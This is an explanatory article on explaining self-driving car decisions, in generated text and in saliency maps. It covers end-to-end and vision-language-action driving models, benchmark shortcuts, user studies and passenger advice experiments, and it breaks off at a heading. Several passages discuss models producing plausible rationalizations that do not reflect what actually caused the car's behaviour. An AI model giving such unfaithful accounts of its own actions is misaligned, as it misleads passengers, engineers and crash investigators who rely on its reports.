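# Explaining self-driving cars in words: the case for text, its uses and its risks

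## How a learned driving system works and who wants it explained

A self-driving car is a vehicle in which software does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. The software uses camera images, often with radar or laser measurements, to plan how the car should move over the next few seconds. For a long time, engineers built this software as a chain of separate programs, each with a job that a person could describe. Many newer systems rely on one neural network that learned to drive from recordings of human drivers. Even when such a network drives well, its developers may be unable to explain why the car braked at a particular corner. Researchers have tried several ways to explain the network's decisions, including heat maps over the camera image (saliency maps). Another proposal is for the car to give its reasons in ordinary sentences.

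Suppose a car is approaching a crosswalk at 40 km/h, having slowed from 50 km/h over the past two seconds. A pedestrian is standing at the curb, and a van ahead has just braked. Over the next few seconds the car slows to 15 km/h, and a display shows the passenger the words "slowing for the pedestrian". Anyone who looks up will see the pedestrian and probably accept this explanation, even though the van was also a reason to slow and software that merely continued the car's recent motion would have slowed too.

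### Separate modules or one network

A modular system splits driving into stages with fixed interfaces between them. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) lists the usual stages as perception, localization, planning and control. Many designs add a prediction stage before planning. At the crosswalk, the perception module outputs a box labeled "pedestrian" with a position on the road. The prediction module estimates whether the person will step out, the planning module picks a path that allows for it, and the control module operates the brakes. Stanley, which in 2005 became the first autonomous vehicle to complete the desert race run by the US defense research agency DARPA, had a modular design (Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues, 2021, *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems*).

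People can read what passes between the modules. If the car fails to slow, an engineer can check the log to see whether the box was missing or the box was there but the prediction was wrong. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, counts the ease of tracing faults among the modular design's main advantages. He also describes its drawbacks. An early mistake, such as a misread traffic light, passes from module to module and can end in a collision. A labeled box also leaves out much of what the camera recorded. For example, the right plan may depend heavily on whether the pedestrian is looking at the traffic or at a phone, but the planner receives only the box.

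End-to-end driving replaces the chain with a single learning task, from sensor data to driving commands, as *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) defines it. In 1989, a system called ALVINN fed a grid of 30 by 32 camera pixels and a coarser grid of laser distances through a network with 29 hidden units, which output a steering curvature. Today's driving models are much larger, but most still learn chiefly by imitation. Developers show the network a recorded scene, compare its output with what the human driver did, and adjust the network's internal numbers to shrink the difference. NVIDIA used 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries for the model described in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025).

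A network trained this way has no readable record of the reasons for its actions. The recording shows what the driver did but not why, so training does not correct a network that brakes at the right moment for the wrong reason. The network turns an image into an output through long arrays of numbers, and ordinary imitation does not require any one of them to stand for "pedestrian". Zablocki and colleagues point out that an expert can know the network's full layout and still be unable to explain the numerical values it has learned.

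The contrast is less sharp than it used to be because, as Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, many current end-to-end systems keep recognizable parts for detecting objects or mapping lanes and train them together with the planner. An engineer may therefore be able to extract a list of detected objects that includes the pedestrian. But the list does not show which objects the plan depended on, and the pedestrian can be on it without affecting the braking. Guan and colleagues warn that joint training can produce a planner that relies on the car's own motion or its route and makes little use of the visual evidence.

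### What goes in and what comes out

Early end-to-end networks output steering angles, but most current ones output a trajectory, a series of planned positions for the car over the next few seconds. A separate controller follows the trajectory, and other software can check it beforehand for collisions or for leaving the road. Alpamayo-R1 outputs 64 positions at ten per second, which covers a little over six seconds of driving. In the crosswalk case, the first positions would be about 1.1 meters apart, and the gaps would shrink to about 0.4 meters as the planned speed fell to 15 km/h.

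Besides images, most driving models receive some ego history, a record of the car's recent speed and positions ("ego" is the field's word for the car that the software drives). At the crosswalk, it would show the drop from 50 to 40 km/h over the last two seconds. A model needs the car's speed to plan sensibly, but it can also use the history as a shortcut. Human drivers mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment ago, so a network that imitates them can score well by continuing the car's recent motion. Researchers call this the copycat problem.

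The images and the ego history contain no words. The text comes from a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which is a driving model built on a language model. It takes in images and produces both text and a trajectory. Given the crosswalk scene, a VLA could write "slowing for the pedestrian" and plan the 64 positions that bring the car down to 15 km/h. In *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduce the design to a formula, a = H(F(x)), where x is the input, F is a large network already trained on images and text, and H is the part that turns F's internal values into an action a. In some designs one model does all of this, while in others the language model runs slowly in the background and passes advice to a conventional planner, which produces the trajectory.

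Alpamayo-R1 is of the first kind, and its order of operations matters for everything that follows:

1. The model takes in the camera images and the ego history.
2. It writes a short reasoning trace, the text that comes before the trajectory. In one of NVIDIA's examples the trace states that the car waits for pedestrians to cross and accelerates once they have cleared the path.
3. A smaller attached network starts from random noise and refines it, by default in ten steps, into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values.
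4. A formula for vehicle motion converts those pairs into positions.

In step 3, the attached network has access to the written reason. It also has access to the language model's stored internal values for the images and the ego history, as *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes. The architecture therefore allows the trajectory to depend on the written reason heavily, a little, or hardly at all.

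Generating text also takes time. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) presents Alpamayo 2 Edge, a successor small enough to run on a car's own computer, which takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to get from camera image to trajectory. The model produces reasoning text only when the situation requires it, so there may be none to consult for a routine stretch of road.

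### How researchers score the driving

The most common score compares the planned trajectory with the one a human driver actually took. The average displacement error, or ADE, is the mean distance in meters between matching points of the two:

ADE = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

where d₁ is the distance between the first planned position and the first recorded one, and so on. If the planned car is level with the recorded car at the first point, 1 meter ahead at the second and 2 meters ahead at the third, the ADE is 1 meter. A common variant, minADE, lets the model propose several trajectories and counts only the best. On NVIDIA's set of difficult scenes, a version of Alpamayo-R1 that wrote reasons had a minADE of 0.868 meters over six seconds, against 0.994 for a version that produced trajectories alone.

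ADE doesn't capture some differences a driver would care about. A plan that stops 1 meter short of the recorded stopping point gets the same score as one that stops 1 meter past it, with the bumper over the crosswalk. The recording also shows only one acceptable way to drive the scene, when there may have been several.

An open-loop test scores a planned trajectory against a recording. The model receives the recorded approach to the crosswalk and outputs a plan, but the recording continues unchanged however bad the plan is. In a closed-loop test, the plan moves a simulated car, and the next image shows the view from the car's new position. If the model brakes late, the car ends up on the crosswalk and the model has to plan from there.

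Two studies show that the choice of test matters, because a planner can score well on a common one without using cameras. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network that received the car's past trajectory and speed but no camera images. On nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives, it matched planners that used cameras and cut the average error by about 20%. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that did without the past trajectory too, relying on little more than the car's current motion and a driving command. Its average error was 0.35 meters, compared with 0.46 for UniAD and 0.37 for VAD, two well-known camera-based systems, when their planners also received the car's motion.

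Li and colleagues then fed VAD blank images. Its object detection collapsed, but its planning scores barely changed. When they instead set the input speed to 100 meters per second, the planned trajectories became absurd. This is partly because 73.9% of the nuScenes data is driving more or less straight ahead. Cameras did help keep planned paths off the curb, which the usual score didn't reflect. The network without images planned paths that ran into the curb 2.93% of the time, compared with 1.59% for UniAD. These results are a problem for explanations, because a fluent sentence generator attached to such a planner would mention the pedestrian even though the plan was based largely on the car's speed.

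VLAs have this problem too. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a VLA that receives a front camera image and three seconds of ego history written into its text prompt. They replaced the image with noise, removed it, or scrambled its parts. Some of these changes had little effect on the driving, while others had a large effect. Open-loop and closed-loop tests also gave different results for how much the model relied on the image.

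Closed-loop tests are better evidence, but they also have limits. NVIDIA ran Alpamayo-R1 through 75 difficult simulated scenes of 20 seconds each. The car left the road in 11% of them, compared with 17% for the version without reasoning. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, a difference well within the margins of error. The other cars and pedestrians in that simulator follow their recorded paths, so they don't react to what the car does. A good score also doesn't require a large model that writes out its reasons. In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), the research group KE:SAI reports that its camera-only driving model, with just 68 million parameters, scored higher than two versions of Alpamayo in the same simulator. The case for written reasons therefore has to rest at least partly on what people can do with them.

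### Who asks, and when

Zablocki and colleagues sort the people who want explanations into three groups: users and citizens; designers and certification bodies; and courts, regulators and insurers. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) gives a longer list that includes pedestrians, repair technicians and accident investigators. Five of these roles cover most of the proposed uses of text explanations.

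| Who | What they want to do with an explanation | What they might ask at the crosswalk | When they need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Decide whether to trust the car | Why are we slowing? | Before the maneuver or as it starts |
| Safety driver | Decide whether to take over | Has the car registered the pedestrian? | During the maneuver |
| Engineer | Find a fault and fix it | Would the car have slowed with nobody there? | After the maneuver, and in testing before release |
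| Accident investigator | Establish what caused a crash | What did the system detect, and when? | After the maneuver |
| Regulator | Judge whether the system belongs on the road | Does it slow for pedestrians in general? | Before the car goes into service, and after incidents |

The table that Zablocki and colleagues give has entries for "before" and "after" but none for "during", so it leaves out the safety driver. Omeiza and colleagues call this person the auxiliary driver, someone in the car who can still take part in the driving. An explanation helps the safety driver only if it arrives in time to act on. At 40 km/h a car covers 11 meters every second, so it travels 22 meters while the driver reads a two-second message. Passengers have no such deadline, but user studies that Zablocki and colleagues cite found that explanations increased trust more when they came before the car acted than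 afterwards.

An crash investigator has plenty of time to study an explanation but may have no witnesses to interview. Omeiza and colleagues use the Molly problem, a case from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl crossing the road alone and no one sees it happen. What the car detected and which rules and signs it acted on would be among the few clues to the cause, so a fluent explanation that misreported either would be worse than no explanation.

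The audiences also differ in how much of the system they need explained. "Slowing for the pedestrian" explains one maneuver, but a regulator wants to know how the car will behave at thousands of crosswalks it hasn't encountered, which no single sentence can explain. Omeiza and colleagues divide the questions people ask a car into "why", "why not" and "what if", and the display at the crosswalk addresses only the first. The engineer's question is a "what if", and answering it requires removing the pedestrian from the scene and rerunning the model.

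A convincing explanation may be enough to reassure a passenger, but engineers and investigators need a true one. An explanation is convincing, or "plausible" in the field's term, if the listener accepts it as a good reason for the maneuver. Most people would accept "slowing for the pedestrian" if a pedestrian were standing at the curb. That explanation is true, or "faithful," if the pedestrian was part of what made the car slow down, which nobody can tell from the sentence alone.

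## The argument for explaining driving in words

Researchers have spent years building systems that produce sentences like "slowing for the pedestrian". Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, attached a sentence generator to a network that drove from camera images. The idea is still current: in September 2026 Chemello (2026), in *New MIT Study Explores Improving Autonomous Driving Tech*, reported on a program that tells a person what it saw and what it was doing. The argument behind this work has four premises and a conclusion:

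1. People need reasons in order to accept a self-driving car, predict what it will do and correct it.
2. A listener can understand a sentence without knowing how the system works.
3. Language can express causes, purposes, rules and "what if" claims, and the reasons for a driving maneuver consist of these.
4. A car can speak its reasons aloud, and passengers can question them and answer with advice.
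5. So a car should explain itself in words.

### What the reasons are for

The first premise combines three motives that Kim and colleagues list separately. One is user acceptance, since riding in a self-driving car takes a lot of trust. Another is understanding, meaning that users should be able to anticipate what the car will do in most situations. The third is communication, since explanations help people convey their preferences to the car and help the car convey its state to them.

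Not every explanation serves all three motives. Kim and colleagues distinguish introspective explanations, which draw on the driving model's internal state, from rationalizations, which justify an action without drawing on that state. They concede that rationalizations can help with acceptance but are less helpful with the other two.

That is a large concession, because passengers may accept a false reason, but it is a poor basis for predicting or correcting what the car does. Suppose the car at the crosswalk slowed because of the van, but the display gives the pedestrian as the reason. The passenger may still be reassured. But they will now expect the car to slow for a pedestrian when there is no van ahead, and it may not. If they find the braking too abrupt and ask the car to be less cautious around pedestrians, they will be correcting something that didn't cause it.

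### Understanding a sentence without understanding the car

According to Kim and colleagues, natural language is inherently understandable and can be useful to someone unfamiliar with the system's design. This is true of a sentence's meaning, since a passenger who has never heard of a neural network knows what "slowing for the pedestrian" means.

How far a passenger should believe the sentence depends on how the system is designed. Two cars could display the same words at the same crosswalk, one using a generator connected to the driving model's internal values and the other using a separate program that had access only to the video, and the passenger couldn't tell which was which. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that even their training examples were often rationalizations, because observers of the recorded drives, rather than the drivers, wrote them.

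It also helps to know what a generator tends to leave out. Kim, Moon and colleagues (2020), in *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules*, criticized the sentences from the 2018 approach as rather shallow. Those sentences tended to mention common objects rather than rarer ones that might matter more, such as construction cones. If a sentence omits the cones, a passenger who doesn't know about this tendency could assume the cones had no effect.

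### Causes, purposes, rules and "what if"

The crosswalk example shows that language can express the four kinds of reason, which is one half of the third premise. The other half, that a driving model's reasons consist of these four kinds, is less certain because each kind of sentence requires something different of the model.

| Kind of reason | Example | What would make it true |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | "Slowing because a pedestrian is at the curb" | The pedestrian's presence contributed to the braking |
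| Purpose | "Slowing to let the pedestrian cross" | The system chose the plan for the sake of that outcome |
| Rule | "Slowing because cars must give way here" | The rule, or something equivalent to it, shaped the plan |
| What if | "With nobody there, the car would have kept its speed" | The model plans no slowing when someone removes the pedestrian and reruns it |

To find out which of these explanations people want, Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025) collected a dataset called HEADD (Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions), described in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*. They made 14 short animated scenes, viewed from above, each with one blue car. In one scene the blue car turns right at a corner where a building blocks the view, then stops for pedestrians at a crosswalk.

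In the first stage, 54 people each watched seven scenes and answered four prompts about each, which produced 1,347 usable responses. They gave a plain description and explained why the car took its actions over others to reach its goal (purpose), how the scene had influenced it (mechanism), and what changes to the scene would have made it act differently (what if). In the second stage, 382 other people rated the 986 responses that were not plain descriptions. Each response received five to seven sets of ratings, and the researchers averaged the scores for satisfaction, completeness and detail into one measure of quality.

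Explanations written for the purpose and mechanism prompts scored about equally well. Their estimated advantages over "what if" explanations were small, at 0.09 for purpose and 0.10 for mechanism, with margins of error that overlap almost completely. For the crosswalk scene, one person wrote that the car was obeying traffic laws and keeping the pedestrians safe, and this explanation scored 4.8 out of 5. Another person's explanation, that the waiting pedestrians and the sharp turn had influenced the car, scored 4.78.

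The case for purpose is that raters gave explanations higher marks for quality and trust when they judged that the explanations mentioned the car's goals, desires or intentions. This held whatever prompt the writer had answered. In a statistical model that included all the measured features, such mentions were the best single predictor of both ratings. Their lead was modest, though. Taken alone, mentions of goals had a correlation of 0.31 with satisfaction, compared with 0.32 for mentions of the road layout or traffic laws. Also, 73% of the rated explanations contained at least two kinds of reason. These results therefore don't show that people want purposes instead of mechanisms.

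People readily talk about goals. Even though the prompt for plain descriptions asked only what the car did, 38% of them included phrases such as "in order to" or "wait to". Half the writers read about a "self-driving car" and half about a "car". The wording made no detectable difference to how much their explanations seemed to mention goals or how highly others rated them. But the questions for raters referred to a self-driving car, so the study doesn't show whether they would judge the same sentences differently if a human were driving.

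### When the car may have no goal

The writers in this study knew the blue car's goal because the researchers had told them its destination. A driving model may receive something similar, such as a route or a command to turn right, so the explanation "turning right to reach the exit" can refer to a real input. "Slowing to keep the pedestrian safe" is harder to match to anything in the model. The drivers in the training recordings presumably wanted to avoid hitting people, but the network was trained only to imitate their movements. It may have developed an internal state that works like the drivers' goal, or it may have learned that cars usually slow when the van ahead does.

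Some planners have explicit objectives. For example, they may score candidate paths by collision risk and travel time. Gyevnar and colleagues see people's preference for explanations that refer to goals as a reason to build systems around an explicit model of goals, since the decisions of such systems would be easier to explain that way.

Defenders of purpose explanations can also reply by citing the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that people adopt an "intentional stance" toward a complex system, treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, because this helps them predict what it will do. On that view, people can be justified in talking about the car's goals even if no one finds a goal inside the network.

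This reply makes the sentence harder to justify than a causal explanation of one maneuver, because the sentence is now a claim about how the car behaves across many situations. Gyevnar and colleagues explain that goals are useful for prediction because they hold when circumstances change. For example, a person who intends to drive home will take another route if the usual one is closed. If the car slows in order to protect the pedestrian, it should also slow when there is no van, and when it had been holding a steady speed before the crosswalk. A driving model that mostly continues the car's own recent motion, or ego history, would fail the second test.

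The study did not measure whether purpose explanations help people predict a car. Gyevnar and colleagues cite earlier experiments on much simpler systems, such as a program that decides whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. In those experiments, "what if" explanations satisfied people more than mechanistic ones and helped them predict the system better. The kind of explanation that scored lowest in HEADD could therefore be the most useful for prediction, though nobody has shown this for driving. Gyevnar and colleagues also warn that a company could exploit talk of goals after a crash. An explanation that presents the car as a driver who wanted to avoid the pedestrian may draw attention away from the people who designed the system.

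### Questions and advice

Kim and colleagues point out that hearing a reason on request is likely to be more convenient for a passenger than replaying a heat map of the camera image. The passenger can also ask follow-up questions, such as whether the car would have slowed with nobody at the curb. But a language model can answer fluently without rerunning the scene, so the answer may be uninformed.

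The more ambitious part of the fourth premise is that people can also use words to influence the driving. In *Grounding Human-to-Vehicle Advice for Self-driving Vehicles*, Kim, Misu and colleagues (2019) built what they believed was the first driving network to take advice in ordinary language. They distinguished advice from direct commands, which they considered risky because a passenger may not be watching the road. Some of the advice was about what to do ("stop at the intersection") and some about what to watch for ("there is a pedestrian crossing"). They collected advice for 5,675 video clips, totaling more than 32 hours of driving.

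Without advice, a comparable network had a median speed error of 3.98 km/h and a median steering error of 3.92 degrees. Advice about what to do reduced the steering error to 3.53 degrees but raised the speed error to 4.25 km/h. Advice about what to watch cut the speed error to 3.28 km/h and the steering error slightly, to 3.78 degrees.

These figures probably overstate how much the advice helped. Annotators watched each clip and described what the driver did, and the researchers then rewrote those descriptions as instructions, so an instruction like "Stop at the intersection" revealed part of the answer. Most of the reduction in speed error also remained when the advice was removed. A version trained to attend to the same parts of the image with or without advice had a speed error of 3.36 km/h when it received none. Most of that benefit seems to have come from using the sentences in training,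 so a passenger giving advice during the ride would have added little.

The 2020 system applied this idea by learning general rules, such as slowing down when the road is wet. It generated a sentence about the scene, converted the sentence into a written action such as "slow down", and used that action as an input when planning a trajectory. Adding this language step to a network that already received the car's speed reduced the median ADE from 1.35 to 0.81 meters. Without the speed input, the median fell only from 2.28 to 2.14 meters.

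Kim and colleagues also tried live advice in a simulator. Their car sometimes failed to stop at red lights in heavy rain and at stop markings on the road. It failed less often when someone told it "the light is red" or "there is a stop sign". These corrections depended on a person noticing what the car had missed. Twenty judges who watched the system reported trusting it slightly more when it gave explanations, and the increase was larger after they saw it accept advice.

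Later tests used language models and instructions closer to what a passenger might say. Martinez-Sanchez, Roy and Greer (2026), in *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning*, gave such instructions to OpenEMMA, an open-source driving model, in 849 recorded scenes. Without instructions, the model occasionally planned paths far outside the scene, which pushed its mean ADE above 6,000 meters. Instructions reduced that mean by 98.7%. Once the researchers removed about twenty scenes with such paths, however, the average instruction made the error slightly worse, at 2.93 meters compared with 2.88 without one. The best instruction for each scene reduced the error by 5.1%, but the researchers identified it by its result, and a passenger would have to choose the wording beforehand.

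In *doPlan*, Roy, Tandon and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test. They collected 5,154 instructions by showing people recorded drives and asking what they would have told a taxi driver to make the car drive that way. They compared four driving models under four conditions: no instruction, the correct instruction, an unrelated one from another drive, and an altered one that asked for something different, such as the left lane instead of the right. If a model uses what the passenger says, the correct instruction should give the lowest error.

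| Instruction given | Alpamayo 2.0 | Alpamayo 1.5 | AutoVLA | OpenEMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.45 | 1.98 | 2.66 | 3.34 |
| Correct | 1.83 | 2.10 | 2.78 | 3.31 |
| Unrelated | 1.82 | 2.11 | 2.85 | 3.36 |
| Altered | 1.86 | 2.08 | 2.87 | 3.34 |

The figures are average displacement errors (ADEs) in meters over five seconds, for 4,315 instructions. Three of the models did worse with the correct instruction than with none, and both versions of Alpamayo did no better with the correct instruction than with a wrong one.

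Timing explains some of this. Where the researchers could match an instruction to a later maneuver, the maneuver began a median of 24.6 seconds after the test point, and only 9.8% of these maneuvers began within the five seconds that the models planned. A car told to turn left in half a minute may be right to do nothing yet. Roy and colleagues therefore looked separately at turns that were about to happen. Alpamayo 2.0 moved toward the requested side 49.3% of the time with the instruction and 48.0% without it. The comparison covers only about 27 turns, but it gives no sign that the model was following directions.

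Making the model more sensitive to language did not solve the problem. Raising the setting that controls how strongly instructions influence Alpamayo 2.0 increased the average gap between the paths it planned under original and altered instructions from 0.22 to 0.68 meters. But in a further test of 387 predictions, the model never moved to the requested side under both the original instruction and its left-right reversal, although some of the reversed requests may have been impossible to carry out. AutoVLA did better. Its planned heading shifted toward the named direction, most strongly when the turn was less than five seconds away. It still shifted somewhat when the turn was over a minute away, so AutoVLA was better at picking up the direction of a turn than its timing.

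### From the premises to the conclusion

Even if all four premises held, the conclusion would need a fifth, that the words describe what actually caused the car's behavior. Without it, the argument supports only giving passengers sentences they can understand and find satisfying, and those sentences could be rationalizations.

The robotaxi company Waymo keeps its voice assistant separate from its driving system. *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) introduces the assistant, which is based on Google's Gemini and has no access to real-time driving data. Riders can ask it to have the car pull over, but it has no other control over the car's movement or route.

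Before Waymo released the assistant, the software researcher Jane Manchun Wong found instructions for an earlier version in the code of Waymo's app. She published them in *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here's the System Prompt*. Under these instructions, the assistant must not explain or comment on the car's real-time actions and must offer a general statement about safety instead. The released version may have different instructions. It does handle requests to pull over, whereas the prototype directed riders to a button. An assistant with no driving data could only guess why the car had slowed at a crosswalk, so the ban prevents it from inventing a reason. But a passenger who asked the prototype why the car was slowing would have been told only that Waymo designs its system with safety as the top priority.

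## Words compared with saliency maps

Kim and colleagues proposed sentences as an improvement on saliency maps, which mark the regions of the camera image that supposedly mattered to a driving network's output. At the crosswalk, such a map might show a bright patch on the pedestrian and a fainter one on the van. In *Explaining vision-based driving models*, Zablocki (2025) rates saliency maps "low" for how easily people understand them and built-in language explanations "high", but he rates neither as faithful. These are one researcher's summary judgments, and whether they hold depends on what a person wants to learn.

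### How a saliency map is made

The simplest maps use gradients. Software picks one number from the model's output, such as the planned speed three seconds ahead, and calculates how much that number would change if each pixel became very slightly brighter. With S for the output and x for the image, the map is

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes several refinements of the basic gradient map. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients as the image fades in from a blank one, which helps when the output has leveled off and small changes to the image no longer affect it. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network. Grad-CAM takes the gradient at the network's last image-filtering layer instead of at the pixels, so its maps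 are coarser.

NVIDIA needed a method fast enough to run while the car was driving. Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, presented one as a debugging tool for engineers. A year later, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network ... Steers a Car*, applied it to PilotNet, a network that turns a road image into a steering angle. Each of PilotNet's five image-filtering layers outputs a stack of grids, with high values where the layer has picked up some learned pattern. VisualBackProp combines them as follows:

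1. It averages the grids in each layer, which leaves one grid per layer.
2. It enlarges the deepest grid to the size of the one before it and multiplies the two, so a spot stays bright only if it is bright in both.
3. It repeats this, layer by layer, until it reaches the camera image.
4. It rescales the result to run from 0 to 1 and lays it over the image.

This procedure doesn't use the steering angle or the later layers that compute it, so a bright region is only a candidate for something that affected the steering. To check, Bojarski and colleagues shifted the bright regions sideways in 200 images, along with a 30-pixel margin. The steering changed nearly as much as when they shifted the whole image, and much less when they shifted only the background. In one of their examples, lane markings and the bases of cars are bright but a line from a crosswalk is not. That makes sense for a network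 that only steers, but it would be alarming in one that also had to brake.

A learned attention map is part of the network itself. In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) built a steering network that reduces the image to a 10-by-20 grid of cells. The network gives each cell a weight, and these 200 weights, which add up to 1, form the map. The network multiplies each cell's contents by its weight before computing the steering. A cell with a weight near zero can contribute almost nothing, but a high weight shows only that the cell could have affected the steering. Kim and Canny compare this to peripheral vision. The network may give weight to bushes because road signs often stand in that part of the image, and then detect no sign there.

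They therefore added a step called causal filtering:

1. Scatter 500 random points over the image, more densely where the attention weights are high.
2. Group points that lie close together into blobs and draw an outline around each blob.
3. Black out one blob and run the network again.
4. Keep the blob on the map if the network's steering prediction suffers, and delete it otherwise.

Causal filtering removed 62% of the blobs in one collection of drives and 58% in another, so most of what the raw attention maps highlighted had no real effect on the steering. The filtering is a simple intervention, a test that changes one thing and measures what else changes, and it gives stronger evidence than a bright patch on a map. However, a road with a blacked-out area is an unusual image, and the network may react to the black area as well as to the missing object.

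### What a map leaves out

Suppose a car stops at an intersection and a saliency map highlights the traffic light. The map doesn't show that the light was red or that red means stop. If the car also drifted slightly to the right, the map doesn't show whether the highlighted region explains the stop or the drift. Kim and colleagues made this criticism of attention maps in 2018. They wrote that attention limits the possible reasons for an action but doesn't tie the action to a region the way "the vehicle slowed down because the light is red" does.

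Even a saliency map that highlights the right place may not show the reason for a model's prediction. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Reason induced visual attention for explainable autonomous driving*, give the example of a model that correctly predicts that a car cannot turn left. Its map highlights the left side of the road, where there are several vehicles and a double solid line that prohibits the turn. The model may have responded to either or both.

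Saliency maps are also bad at showing how two reasons combine. In a simplified version of the crosswalk example, p is 1 if the pedestrian is there, v is 1 if the van is braking, and the output S is 1 if the car slows. Values of p and v between 0 and 1 represent an object that has partly faded in. One car slows if either reason is present, while another slows only if both are. The table shows how much credit three methods give the pedestrian when both reasons are present. The van gets the same credit.

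| Method | Either is enough: S = min(1, p + v) | Both are necessary: S = p × v |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, from an empty scene | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drop in S after masking the pedestrian alone | 0 | 1 |

Integrated Gradients gives the same map for both cars, although one would slow for a pedestrian with no van around and the other would drive on. The gradient and the masking test give different results for the two cars. But when either object is enough to make the car slow, they give zero to both, so causal filtering would delete both patches and the map would show no reason for slowing. Words can express the difference easily: "either the pedestrian or the van would have been enough". Checking whether that is true requires masking the two objects together as well as separately.

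The toy example illustrates a general result. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that Integrated Gradients and a related method called SHAP can do no better than random guessing at working out how a model behaves. Their proof covers model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks. They recommend choosing a specific question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it, which can work better than many elaborate attribution methods.

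When two inputs tend to occur together, such as a pedestrian at a crosswalk and a braking van, two equally accurate models can rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful to each model, include every input and stay the same across models. If a company retrains its driving model, the saliency map could therefore change even if the car drives just as well. Explanations in words have the same problem, since "mainly because of the pedestrian" is also a ranking.

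### Whether the map depends on the model

By 2018 there were many saliency methods, and researchers often chose between them by how sensible the maps looked. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of whether a map depends on the network it is supposed to explain. One replaces the network's learned values with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. The other trains a copy of the network to memorize shuffled labels. If a map barely changes in either test, it cannot explain what the original network learned.

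Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, since their maps changed when the researchers scrambled the network. Guided backpropagation failed; its maps stayed the same however much of the network they scrambled. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. Its pattern of positive and negative values disappeared almost immediately, but a person looking at the map could still make out the bird in the photo after several rounds of scrambling. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without a trained network, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. This is a particular worry for driving, because lane markings, curbs and cars all have strong edges, so an edge detector would highlight much of what a careful driver looks at.

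*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that whether a method passes the 2018 randomization tests depends on the task. It used images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in these images and passed. So a method that fails the tests on one task may still be useful on others. Passing also doesn't prove that a method is faithful, since its maps can change with the network and still highlight the wrong things.

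A similar dispute arose over attention, mostly about networks that process text. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that attention weights often didn't correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could lead to the same predictions. In reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) argued that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to take the rest of the model into account. The alternative weights did poorly on one of its tests, which suggested that the original weights carried information the alternatives lacked. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) looked only at tasks where attention did agree with other measures of importance, and concluded from experiments with people that attention maps still didn't work as explanations for building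 trust and reliance.

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tests the related idea that a model is more reliable when its attention is sharply focused. Across three families of models that answer questions about images, sharp attention was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. A simple readout of the model's internal values did much better, scoring above 0.95 for two of the three families on a measure where chance is 0.5. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026), which uses the same models and test procedure, reports that attention explained at most 8% of the variation in correctness. These models don't drive, and a wrong answer can still have a faithful map. But the results are a reason not to trust a car more just because its map has one neat bright spot on the pedestrian.

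### What a sentence leaves out

"Slowing for the pedestrian" gives the cause and the action, but not which of several pedestrians is meant, how far away that person is, how much the car will slow or where it will stop. A longer sentence could include all this, but a passenger would need more time to take it in, and a safety driver might not have that time. A picture can show position and extent at a glance.

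People notice these gaps when they need to act on the information. *Effects of Multimodal Explanations for Autonomous Driving on Driving Performance, Cognitive Load, Expertise, Confidence, and Trust* (2024) includes interviews with people who had watched an autonomous car drive and received different kinds of explanation. Those who heard descriptions of what the car was doing were unsure about the details, and many asked for a line on the road showing the car's path. One wanted to see "how much to go left". The group that saw such a line and heard the car's reasons for its actions seemed far more satisfied than the others, though some still wanted visual help with when and how hard to brake.

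Readers also can't tell why a sentence leaves something out. If it mentions only the pedestrian, the van may have been irrelevant, or the generator may have stopped at one reason. A saliency map, by contrast, assigns a value to every part of the image, so a dark patch on the van marks it as unimportant.

### Whether readers notice a bad explanation

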